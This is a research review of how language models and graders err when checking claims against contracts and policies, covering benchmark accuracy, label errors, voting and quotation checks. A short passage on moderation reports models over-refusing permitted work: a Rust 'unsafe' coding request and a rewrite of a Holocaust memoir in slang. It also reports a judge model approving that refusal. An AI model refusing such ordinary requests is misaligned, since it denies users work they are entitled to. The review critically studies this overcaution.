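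Models can agree on an answer and still be wrong. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models whether parts of rules, including some from the EU's AI Act, needed judgement or only a mechanical check. The models agreed more when given more prescriptive instructions with worked examples, but their accuracy was 57.7% with them and 88.8% without. The accuracy figures are uncertain because a model had assigned most of the reference labels.

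People disagree much as models do when a rule does not cover a case. In one case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three model judges agreed on which legal citation a candidate had omitted. The marking rules did not cover such an answer, and the six graders placed it in three different bands.

### Consequences for moderation and grading

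Nit-picking and keyword matching lead to needless flags and refusals. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that some larger models refused a request for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language where the word names an ordinary feature. Smaller models answered it. The researchers suspect that excessive safety training caused the refusals, so this is not direct evidence of a model misapplying a written policy, but the mistake is similar.

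SafePyramid can't show how often a moderator would flag an innocent conversation, because its chatbots break five to seven rules per conversation on average. This matters for a real service, where most conversations may break none.

A judge can also encourage refusals by approving them. One user asked a model to rewrite in modern slang a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, and the model refused. Gemini judged that the refusal complied with the policy, while Claude judged that the user was entitled to the rewrite. Constitutional AI, a training method that He and colleagues describe, uses such judgements as the training signal, so a model trained on Gemini's verdict would learn to refuse similar requests.

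OpenAI deals with some of this ambiguity by giving its grader a short note with each prompt on what compliance means in that case. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 such prompts. Guo and Wolfe found that the notes made grading more accurate, although in principle the specification should be enough. When the grader and a person disagree, reviewers check whether the note, the grader or the person was wrong. Guo and Wolfe do not say how often each was at fault.

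The reported compliance rates range from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. These rates depend on the grader, since Claude's and o3's flagging rates differ by nearly 13 points. Comparing models under the same grader is safer than relying on the absolute figures.

When a check misses a condition in a policy, it lets violations pass. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose any "material" conflict of interest within three business days. An automated check that looks only for a mention of a conflict will approve every disclosure that contains one, without assessing whether the conflict was material. Systems that send difficult cases to a stronger model or a person don't catch this error, because the check never marks the case as difficult.

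## How the errors are measured

Researchers often report a single accuracy figure, the share of a model's answers that match the reference labels. This figure does not show whether the model tends to reject supported claims or to accept unsupported ones.

### One accuracy, opposite errors

Suppose that two models label the same 200 claims, of which the document entails 90, contradicts 20 and does not mention 90. The first model is strict:

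| Reference label | Answered entailment | Answered contradiction | Answered not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 62 | 2 | 26 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Not mentioned | 3 | 1 | 86 |

The second is lenient:

| Reference label | Answered entailment | Answered contradiction | Answered not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 86 | 1 | 3 |
| Contradiction | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Not mentioned | 27 | 5 | 58 |

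Correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Both models answer 160 correctly, an accuracy of 80%, but the strict model makes 28 false rejections and 4 false acceptances, while the lenient one makes 4 false rejections and 30 false acceptances. Which model is safer depends on the claim. Wrongly accepting a claim that a contract permits something can lead to a breach, and so can wrongly rejecting a claim that it requires something.

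Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 20 contradictions count as much as the 90 entailments. The last row of the next table adds a third model, which labels every contradiction "not mentioned" and correctly labels 80 of the 90 claims in each of the other two groups.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, entailment | F1, contradiction | F1, not mentioned | Macro-F1 |
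|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 79% | 69% | 82% | 77% |
| Lenient | 80% | 83% | 76% | 76% | 79% |
| Never answers "contradiction" | 80% | 89% | 0% | 80% | 56% |

Macro-F1 shows the third model's weakness but barely separates the other two, because F1 combines precision and recall. On entailment, the strict model has a precision of 94% and a recall of 69%, while the lenient one has a precision of 74% and a recall of 96%. Precision and recall have to be reported separately to show whether a model tends to miss entailments or to report ones that aren't there.

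### Ten systems on the same contracts

Real systems differ in the same way. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran ten systems on the full ContractNLI test set for *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. Nine were language models, and the tenth, Jev, picks from fixed options instead of writing text. For each contract, a system received the full text and labelled all 17 claims in one request. The last three columns show, for each reference label, the share of claims that the system labelled correctly.

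| System | Accuracy | Entailment | Contradiction | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 91.7% | 61.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.6% | 90.0% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.5% | 91.3% | 63.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.4% | 90.5% | 55.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 93.6% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 91.6% | 62.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 79.1% | 84.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% |
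| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.0% | 93.3% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| Jev | 77.4% | 86.9% | 77.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 74.2% | 77.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |

The top five models score within 1.4 percentage points of one another, but they make different mistakes. GPT-6 Astra made 380 errors and Claude Sonnet 5 made 368. Astra mislabelled 262 of the claims that the contract does not mention, while Sonnet mislabelled 177. Sonnet missed 99 of the 220 contradictions, while Astra missed 56.

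All ten systems did better on entailment than on "not mentioned", and 69% of Astra's errors were on claims that the contract leaves open. On these contracts, systems usually fail by finding an answer where the annotators found none. Overly strict reading can explain only a small part of the errors, since Astra rejected just 6% of the entailed claims.

The systems ran at different reasoning settings, so the table does not compare them at their best. Astra used high reasoning effort and cost about 9 cents per contract, while Gemini 3.5 Flash used minimal reasoning, cost about a seventh of a cent per contract and scored slightly higher. The smallest Qwen model reached its output limit on six contracts, and Zhang and colleagues counted all 102 missing labels as wrong. If those labels had all been correct, the model would still have scored only 79.1%.

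### Asking about the same claim twelve times

Showing a model other claims does not change what the contract supports, so the answer to the original claim should stay the same. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took one claim from each of 30 contracts and asked about it in four ways:

- with no other claim visible;
- with all 17 claims visible, but asking for only this label;
- asking for all 17 labels, with this one first;
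- asking for all 17 labels, with this one last.

They made each request three times, which gave twelve answers per claim.

When the systems were shown the other claims, between 4 and 15 of the roughly 90 paired answers changed, depending on the system. Much of this change does not appear in the accuracy scores. Qwen 3.5 9B changed 15 answers, eight from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, for a net gain of one. The 4B model changed nine answers, but its score stayed the same.

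The visible claims may not have caused all of these changes, because answers also vary between identical requests. The 4B model's nine changes involved six claims, and its answers to all six varied in this way too. In another case, GPT-5.6 Terra judged whether the receiving party may share information with its employees. It answered "not mentioned", which matched the reference label, when that claim came first in the request, and "contradiction" when it came last. Terra returned the labels in the same alphabetical order both times, so output order probably does not explain the change.

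A model can give the same wrong answer every time. GPT-6 Astra gave one answer all twelve times for 28 of the 30 claims, but six of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent on only 25 claims, but only one of those answers was wrong. Sonnet judged 24 claims correctly all twelve times, the most of any model, and the smallest Qwen model judged 17, the fewest.

The researchers then tested four systems on one claim from each of the other 93 contracts:

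| System | Mean accuracy | Same answer all 12 times | Correct all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75.3% | 84 | 67 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.6% | 77 | 66 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0% | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 76 | 70 | 6 |

When all twelve answers agreed, Sonnet was right 92% of the time and Jev 80%. The four systems made 42 persistent errors in total, 28 of them on claims whose reference label was "not mentioned". The systems called 18 of those claims entailed and 10 contradicted.

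Sonnet and Jev tended to err on different kinds of claims here too. Sonnet averaged 66% on contradictions and 85% on "not mentioned", while Jev had 92% and 60%. Only 13 of the 93 claims were contradictions, so Sonnet's 55% for contradictions on the full test set is more reliable than the 66%.

In a separate run on the original 30 claims, Sonnet was asked about each claim twelve times with an identical request. It gave the same answer every time for 29 claims, and that answer was wrong for five of them. With the four kinds of request, it was consistent on only 23 claims and persistently wrong on one.

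#### No shared trend with length

Zhang and colleagues also divided the 93 contracts into three equal groups by length.

| System | Shortest third | Middle third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81% | 75% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 80% | 86% |

Only Jev got steadily worse. Each group has only 31 claims, and the groups differ in their mix of claims and labels, which could easily produce swings of this size. The longest contract has 6,267 words, so the result does not conflict with the decline other researchers found on documents of hundreds of pages.

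#### Why voting did not help

A common way to use repeated answers is to take a majority vote. Suppose that a model answers a particular claim correctly with probability p each time, and that the answers are independent. The chance that at least two of three answers are correct is:

3p² − 2p³

If a model judges a claim correctly with probability p, the majority of three independent judgments is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.8 this is 0.90, so voting helps. For p = 0.3 it is 0.22, so voting makes a wrong result more likely, and for p = 0 voting changes nothing. Voting therefore raises overall accuracy only if the gains on claims the model usually, but not always, gets right exceed the losses on claims it usually gets wrong.

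Voting among three answers from the same system changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points on the 93 contracts, and by between −0.4 and +1.1 points on the original 30 claims. Chance could explain all of these differences, and each vote costs three times as much as a single answer. Persistent errors, which such votes cannot fix, made up 42% of Sonnet's errors on the 93 contracts and 74% of Jev's. The researchers did not test votes among different systems, which might do better.

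### Open models against a method from 2021

An organisation with confidential documents may need a model that runs on its own computers. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested ten open models on ContractNLI with government inspectorates in mind. They used compressed versions that fit on consumer hardware and did not train them on the task. For comparison, they retrained Span NLI BERT, the system Koreeda and Manning published with the dataset.

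| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Span NLI BERT, retrained | 86.9% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 81.2% |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 79.3% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 76.0% |
| Ministral-3 3B, the lowest | 57.5% |

The 2021 system also beat all ten systems in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, including GPT-6 Astra. It was weaker on contradictions, with an F1 of 0.34 compared with 0.44 for Gemma-4 26B. Baratov and colleagues apparently average this score over the 17 claims, so a claim with very few contradictions counts as much as one with many. Their F1 figures are therefore not comparable with scores that pool all the contradictions.

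Accuracy hardly changed when the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, varied between 0.1 and 0.5. Turning off Gemma-4 26B's extended reasoning and making the model answer in a fixed format raised its accuracy to 82.7%. Gemma's result depends slightly on the set-up, but no set-up came close to the older method's accuracy.

#### Token probabilities as a warning sign

If a model assigned lower probabilities to its wrong labels than to its right ones, a user could have a person check the labels with low probabilities. Baratov and colleagues tested each reference label separately for this difference. Only the two smallest Gemma models showed it reliably for all three labels. Four models showed it for one or two labels, and four, including Gemma-4 26B, showed it for none.

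The evidence against Gemma-4 26B is weaker than it looks. In one run on "not mentioned" claims, the model's probabilities separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.83, where 1 is complete separation, but the p-value was 0.01. With 903 such claims, a difference that large should give a far smaller p-value, so the test probably covered only a few answers. Users should still check whether a model's probabilities track its errors before relying on them.

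### Did the older method learn the annotators' habits?

Span NLI BERT is a small, old model, but it was trained on thousands of labels from the same annotators who labelled the test set. It may have learned how those annotators settled doubtful cases, which a general model could not learn without those labels.

*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 6,477 ContractNLI labels, without explanations or supporting passages. Accuracy on the test set rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, higher than that of Span NLI BERT or GPT-6 Astra. The model gained a net 311 correct answers, 275 of them on claims that the contract does not mention.

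The model may have learned, in part, which label is most common for each claim. Always giving that label, without reading the contract, scores 65.9%. But when the researchers adjusted the untrained model's answers to fit these patterns, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, about an eighth of the gain from training.

For 253 training examples, two models failed to produce the annotators' label in 42 attempts per example. Three of the 17 claims account for 153 of these examples: that confidential information includes only technical information, that the recipient must return or destroy some of it when the agreement ends, and that the recipient may copy some of it. After training on all the labels, the 9B model matched the annotators on 87.0% of test judgements about these three claims. A version trained without the 253 examples, on reasoning that led to the annotators' label, matched them on 66.1%.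 This would make sense if the annotators read such clauses in a consistent way that the models did not share. For instance, they had to decide whether a duty to return documents on request counts as a duty to return them when the agreement ends.

Among general models, GPT-5.2 scored 80.8% in the same study, and GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, scored 81.8% in the September tests. The prompts differed, but such a small improvement also suggests that ability is not the main obstacle.

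The trained model's lead has two other possible explanations. ContractNLI has been public since 2021, so training may have helped the model recall labels it had already memorised. Training may also have taught it a useful skill, such as not inferring an answer when the contract doesn't give one. Testing the model on new contracts labelled by different lawyers would help distinguish these explanations. If it lost its lead on those contracts, it had mostly learned the first annotators' habits.

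### Paired true and false claims

Scoring claims in pairs prevents a model from doing well just because it tends to answer "true" or "false". *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known example, NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". People who had read 67 novels, nearly all of them published in 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them. Each pair contains a true claim and a slightly altered false one. The model reads the whole book, judges one claim at a time, and earns credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly.

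In a published example pair from NoCha, one claim is that a character can't work out which portal a certain key opens, and the other is that she can. The key is in fact the cure for a poison, so a reader who knows this can tell which claim is true.

A model that always answers "true" would get 50% of the individual claims right but none of the pairs. Guessing each claim at random would get about 25% of the pairs right. GPT-4o had the best score, 55.8% of the pairs, and none of the open models beat chance. Since a failed pair can still contain one correct answer, GPT-4o must have got between 56% and 78% of the individual claims right. Human readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels in a sample of 152 claims.

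The models did better on pairs of claims that could be checked against a sentence or two (59.8% on average) than on pairs that required reasoning over the whole book (41.6%). Retrieval did not help GPT-4o, which scored 58.2% with the whole book and 51.0% with the 50 most relevant excerpts on a shared set of about 350 pairs. Karpinska and colleagues found that the models' explanations were often inaccurate even when the label was right.

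The NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books to the benchmark in November 2024, according to *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. The 2024 scores are out of date, but the scoring method is still useful. For clause 2 of the invented non-disclosure agreement, one claim in a pair might state that the Recipient has thirty days to return or destroy all copies, and the other that it has ninety. NoCha has no "not mentioned" label, so a version for contracts would need a third claim that the document neither supports nor contradicts.

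### Scoring the evidence

Another check is whether the model can point to the text that supports its answer. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* compared the passages that models quoted with those the ContractNLI annotators had marked. It also measured how often all of a model's quotes appeared word for word in the contract.

| System | Accuracy | Evidence F1 | Answers with only exact quotations |
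|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 0.49 | 48.7% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 78.6% | 0.63 | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 0.59 | 70.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untrained | 74.7% | 0.49 | 59.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on labels | 89.6% | 0.56 | 72.9% |

GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the untrained models but tied for the lowest evidence score. Someone who has to check each answer against the contract might be better off with Gemma-4 31B.

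The evidence scores look low partly because the annotators marked about two passages per claim, while the Qwen models quoted little more than one. Quoting so few would limit the Qwen models' F1 to about 0.73 even if every quotation were correct. Around 83% to 88% of the passages the models quoted matched the annotators' evidence. A passage the annotators didn't mark may also support the claim, and a quotation can be exact but irrelevant.

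ContractNLI marks no evidence for claims labelled "not mentioned", so evidence scoring can't check these claims, on which current models make most of their errors.

### Coding the causes by hand

Finding the cause of an error still requires a person to read the document, the claim and the model's explanation. That person should first check whether the reference label is defensible, and only then decide whether the model overlooked a cue, nit-picked or made an erroneous inference. If several people code the errors, they need to agree on a standard of entailment beforehand, work separately and report how often their codes match. The model's explanation is useful evidence but does not prove how the model reached its label.

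In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked by hand a set of claims that models had apparently got wrong. Two people examined each case and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable. This took about four minutes per case, and they agreed on only 52.4% of cases in the first round. They then reviewed many of the disagreements.

### Wrong and ambiguous reference labels

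Seo and colleagues looked for faults in dataset labels. They collected 1,749 pairs of a document and a claim from 14 public datasets, each pair labeled supported or not supported. Four language models judged every pair. When at least one model disagreed with the label, three automatic judges assessed the model's reasoning, and people examined the 344 pairs that passed this assessment.

| Finding | Pairs | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
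|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Wrong label | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

The model was clearly at fault in only a fifth of the cases that people examined. In one ambiguous case, the claim used the name "Red Devils" where the document had "United". Readers might not accept the claim unless they knew that both names refer to the football club Manchester United.

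The published totals also show that most of the wrong labels changed from "not supported" to "supported". The number of "supported" pairs rose by 21 after the corrections, even though the researchers had removed the ambiguous pairs. At least 69 of the 117 wrong labels must therefore have changed in that direction. The original annotators had wrongly rejected these claims, so a model that accepted one would have been scored as making a false acceptance.

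The faulty labels affected the ranking of models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, came second of nine on the original labels and fifth after the clean-up. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the pairs first. Their method also misses any wrong label that all four models also gave.

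*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found three recurring sources of bad labels in other benchmarks. The most common was a rule used to build the benchmark, which marked an answer as correct because it satisfied the rule, not because it was better. The other two were mistakes copied from an older dataset and questions with no stable best answer. In the terms-of-service audit, the cookie label came from a misreading, but the labels for the opposite claims also came from a rule.

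*HARDEN* rewrites test cases to make them harder but keeps the original labels, so it may copy mistakes in those labels. Its rewrites lowered accuracy on ContractNLI by an average of 15.6%. Human reviewers checked whether the labels still held for the two other datasets, but not for ContractNLI, so some of the drop may come from rewrites that changed the right answer.

#### The ceiling on the score

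If a share e of the labels is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 1 − e. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with 16.8% of the ContractNLI labels, and the last column below gives the largest share of those disagreements that wrong labels could explain.

| Wrong labels | Highest score for a fully correct model | Share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 12% |
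| 5% | 95% | 30% |
| 6.7% | 93.3% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% |

The better the model, the larger this share becomes, because its own errors shrink and the wrong labels remain.

Ambiguous claims lower the ceiling further. If a share a of the claims is ambiguous and a good reader matches the label on half of them, the expected score is:

1 − e − a/2

With the rates Seo and colleagues found, this is 1 − 0.067 − 0.045, or about 89%. The one-half figure is an assumption, and people who disagree often split less evenly.

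Seo and colleagues did not include ContractNLI, so its true rate may be higher or lower. The strict relabelling in *Know Your Limits* changed more than a quarter of the labels it covered, mostly because it applied a different standard. A model that followed the strict standard perfectly would still be marked wrong on those items in the original test.

A model can also exceed the ceiling by learning the annotators' mistakes. If they misread a type of clause the same way every time, a model trained on their labels will learn the misreading and be marked correct for it. A model can't learn random slips, so unless the 9B model had memorised the test, its 89.6% suggests that such slips affect no more than about a tenth of the labels. The share of wrong labels could still be far larger than the 1.4 points that separate the five best systems in the September tests.

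## What reduces the errors, and what it costs

Of the remedies covered in earlier sections, retrieving more passages cut GPT-4o's false rejections, logic solvers exposed unstated assumptions, and training on the annotators' labels raised a small model's score. Voting among repeated answers changed little. The remedies below change how a model checks a claim. Many also make it more or less likely to accept claims in general, so when one type of error falls, another often rises.

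### Overlooked cues: checking passages, then the whole document

A model that reads a long text in one go may miss a detail, and a model that reads it in pieces may miss a connection between two of them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, combined the two approaches to check answers that a chatbot had written from a source text:

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims without seeing the source text, keeping qualifiers such as negations and quantities.
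2. Software cuts the text into windows of 25 sentences, each sharing ten with the next. The model labels every claim against every window. One contradiction makes the provisional label "contradiction". Failing that, one entailment makes it "entailment".
3. The model checks each claim against the whole text. The prompt may point to a promising window, but the model has to find the evidence again and can change the label.
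4. If any claim is contradicted or not mentioned, the system flags the whole answer.

In a small example with two-sentence windows, one sentence of a policy says that only the free trial can be extended, another says that only new users with a verified identity can extend it, and a third sets the extension at seven days. No window contains all three sentences, so the claim that verified new users can extend the trial by seven days is labeled "not mentioned" after step 2 and "entailment" after step 3. The laboratory contract would need a different correction, because the window with clause 4 suggests "entailment" and only the other clauses reverse that label.

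The researchers tested the procedure on two datasets, RAGTruth++ with 408 answers and RAGTruth-Enhance with 2,675. In the table, Vectara uses its own model, the three middle rows use GPT-4o mini, and the last row uses GLM-4.7. The counts were calculated for this report from the published precision and recall, and are given per 100 unfaithful answers, meaning answers with at least one unsupported claim. A false acceptance is an unfaithful answer that the checker misses, and a false rejection is a faithful answer that it flags.

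| Method | Caught, RAGTruth++ | Wrongly flagged, RAGTruth++ | Caught, RAGTruth-Enhance | Wrongly flagged, RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, a commercial detector | 27 | 0 | 61 | 7 |
| One prompt with the full text | 63 | 10 | – | – |
| Without step 3 | 66 | 11 | 88 | 21 |
| All four steps | 72 | 13 | 92 | 26 |
| All four steps, using GLM-4.7 | 98 | 23 | 99 | 50 |

Yu and colleagues report an 83% improvement in F1 over the best competing detector on RAGTruth++. Much of that improvement comes from using a language model at all, since a single prompt to GPT-4o mini caught 63 of every 100 unfaithful answers. Their four-step method caught nine more and wrongly flagged three more. It helped more with locating the faulty part of an answer, raising F1 from 0.08 to 0.40.

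The full-text check in step 3 made the system flag 8% to 10% more answers, so it turned more acceptances into rejections than the reverse. The free-trial example suggests the opposite, that the check mainly reverses rejections of supported claims. The added strictness is useful for a contract full of exceptions, but it also raised the number of false rejections.

Shorter windows had a similar drawback. With windows of 15 sentences instead of 25, and an overlap of five, precision fell from 0.77 to 0.68, probably because more windows give the model more chances to find a spurious contradiction. The researchers also found that the system still sometimes flags faithful answers over small differences in wording, and sometimes fails to flag an answer that presents a tentative statement as fact.

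The source texts were often only dozens of sentences long, and the researchers did not count how many errors came from overlooked cues. The results are therefore indirect evidence about long contracts.

The procedure cost about one cent per answer. With these windows, the model processes roughly 2.7 times the length of the text for each claim, including the overlaps and the final full reading. A contract of 1,000 sentences would have 66 windows, so checking 17 claims separately would take more than 1,100 requests.

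### Erroneous inferences: a quotation for every claim

If a model has to quote the text behind each claim, software can check that the quotation appears in the document, and a reader can check whether it fully supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the relevant guideline sections and had to attach a short, exact quotation to every clinical claim in its answer.

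Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotations alone supported every point of the claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases, and their labels matched the model's on 91% and 89% of them.

| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Claims supported after a second search |
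|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

When a real quotation didn't fully support a claim, it was most often because the claim contained an extra detail. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia. Its quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. Of the model's 401 such cases, 347 involved an extra detail. In another 40 the claim was stronger than the quoted recommendation, and in nine it covered more people. Claims that are too strong or too broad are closer to erroneous inferences, whereas an extra detail may be correct but lack a quotation.

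Long sentences made the problem worse. The quotations fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims under 25 words, but only 28% of those of 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 did better at every length.

When a claim had an unsupported detail, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence. It returned a real passage for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 such claims. No separate judge checked whether these passages completed the support, so the last column may be somewhat too high. Even so, a system that rejected every claim without a sufficient quotation would discard 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims, and about three quarters of those rejections would be wrong.

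People also cite too little evidence. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 230 claims in human-written logical derivations that did not follow from the premises cited for them. Most of the claims did follow from the full set of premises, but the citations were incomplete. One derivation concluded that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician who sat in two parliaments, but cited only the premise about the parliaments. An insufficient quotation is therefore a reason to search again before rejecting a claim.

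When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for a quotation that supports every point of the claim, the share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and quotations became about 27% longer. The gain for Claude Opus 5 is probably smaller than it looks, because its score with the original prompt varied between 37% and 43% over three runs. The smallest GPT model, GPT-4.1 mini, did worse with the new prompt.

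A quotation from a contract can't show that the contract doesn't mention something, or that no other clause changes the one quoted. A model could quote clause 4 of the laboratory contract word for word and still be wrong about publication.

Another option is to add a more cautious checker. *InteGround* (2025) found that language models tend to accept incomplete evidence and fill the gaps from their own knowledge. Showing them the verdict of a specialised entailment model made them more conservative, but their overall performance fell.

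### Nit-picking: telling the model how much support is enough

A prompt can define what counts as entailment. The prompt in *VeriTrail* (2025) requires that a careful reader would naturally infer the whole claim without making assumptions, and specifies that the text need not state the claim explicitly. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) also allows reasonable inferences that combine several statements. Both prompts instruct the model not to reject a paraphrase, but the one in *RankJudge* leaves more room for mistaken inferences.

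The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) tells the model to answer "refuted" only when a claim conflicts with an explicit statement, and gives three worked examples. Without this rule, according to the paper, a model confuses missing evidence with contrary evidence and overcounts false claims. In a contract, the rule could cause the opposite error. The invented non-disclosure agreement bars disclosure to anyone except employees, which rules out an outside accountant without mentioning accountants. A model that takes "explicit" too literally would answer "not mentioned".

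Models do not always follow a stated standard, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested five models under the strict one. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they forbid any assumption beyond the text but also refer to "reasonable implications". One of their examples is also debatable. The text lets a company disclose confidential information to affiliates, and the instructions label the claim that the company may disclose confidential information "neutral". A strict reader could accept that claim, since disclosing to affiliates is still disclosing. The label makes sense only if the claim means disclosure to anyone.

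Verma's stricter prompt for checking citations had mixed effects. A clean test of strictness would change only the threshold. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) has a suitable design, which uses strict and lenient versions of the same six-part safety policy. A similar test on contracts would need a set of reference labels for each standard to distinguish nit-picking from correct strictness.

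#### Lists of acceptable assumptions

Another approach is to specify which bridging assumptions the model may use. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which deals with structured data, a person responsible for each source approves a list of permitted steps from its stored data to claims about the world. If no step on the list applies, the system declines to answer. Similarly, a lawyer could approve the rule that an exception to a ban is a permission. Such a list makes the standard visible, but if it were incomplete, the system would reject claims that any reader would accept.

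*VeriCoT* (2025) uses a more flexible method, because nobody has to list the premises in advance. One model lists the premises that an argument needs, and another checks whether each comes from the source or is acceptable common sense. But the second model may accept an assumption that a lawyer would dispute.

#### The weakest assumption

Asking for the weakest assumption that would change the verdict sounds more precise, but it has a trivial answer. Let P be the document, C the claim and X the added assumption. In classical logic:

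P and X together entail C exactly when X entails "if P, then C".

The weakest possible X is therefore always "if P, then C". *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments with unstated parts, notes that adding this conditional makes any conclusion follow. For the non-disclosure agreement, X would be "if the contract says this, then employees may see the information", which gives a lawyer nothing to assess.

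A better prompt asks for a general assumption that a reader can judge without knowing the claim, such as the rule about exceptions and permissions. The answer can then be conditional, as in *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), a method for mathematical problems that labels each assumption as supported or missing. A model reviewing the agreement would answer that employees may see the information if an exception to the ban counts as permission. Readers with different standards can use that answer. Wang and colleagues propose showing lawyers the deciding assumptions, with a similar aim.

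### Ambiguity: extra labels, listed readings and human review

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models avoid taking a side by using the label "conflicting" for factual claims with evidence both for and against them. Conflicting evidence is different from ambiguous wording, but both make a model more likely to give a firm answer where the label should record a split.

A panel of three older models voted on 150 claims with conflicting evidence and 100 with evidence on one side only. When the options were "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", the panel chose "supports" or "refutes" for 133 of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Adding a fourth label, with detailed instructions and examples, cut this to 28, but the panel's accuracy on the one-sided claims fell from 95% to 78%.

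For newer models, the instructions mattered as much as the label. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 63% of the conflicting claims when given only a brief description of each label, compared with 29% when given the detailed instructions. Xu is inconsistent about whether the detailed instructions also caused more false "conflicting" labels. The published table implies that they added 2 to 15 false labels per 100 one-sided claims, depending on the model.

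Xu also had four models list the evidence for and against each claim before judging it, with their reasoning settings off or at a minimum:

| Model | Took a side on conflicting claims, without list | Took a side on conflicting claims, with list | False "conflicting" labels, without list | False "conflicting" labels, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 8% |
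| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 39% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 18% | 13% |

For GPT-5.6 Terra, the list prevented 17 unjustified verdicts and added 11 false "conflicting" labels. In 18 of the 27 cases where the model still chose one side, its own list contained evidence for the other. GPT-OSS-120B improved with no measurable drawback.

The reference labels are uncertain, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable judgements. When two reviewers independently sorted 20 of the claims, they agreed on only ten, and there was no claim where both thought the conflict should stand.

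#### Listing the readings

When wording is ambiguous, a list of possible readings is more useful than just "depends on the reading", because it shows what the answer depends on. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) asks a model for up to five interpretations of a question, with an answer for each, or only one if the question is clear. For the tenancy agreement, this method would label the claim that rent is due every two weeks "entailment" if "biweekly" means every two weeks, and "contradiction" if it means twice a week.

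Users probably have to ask for the different readings in the prompt. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes models that recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. That paper and the method of listing interpretations both concern ambiguous questions, so neither shows how well models find the different readings of a contract clause.

#### Passing doubtful cases to a person

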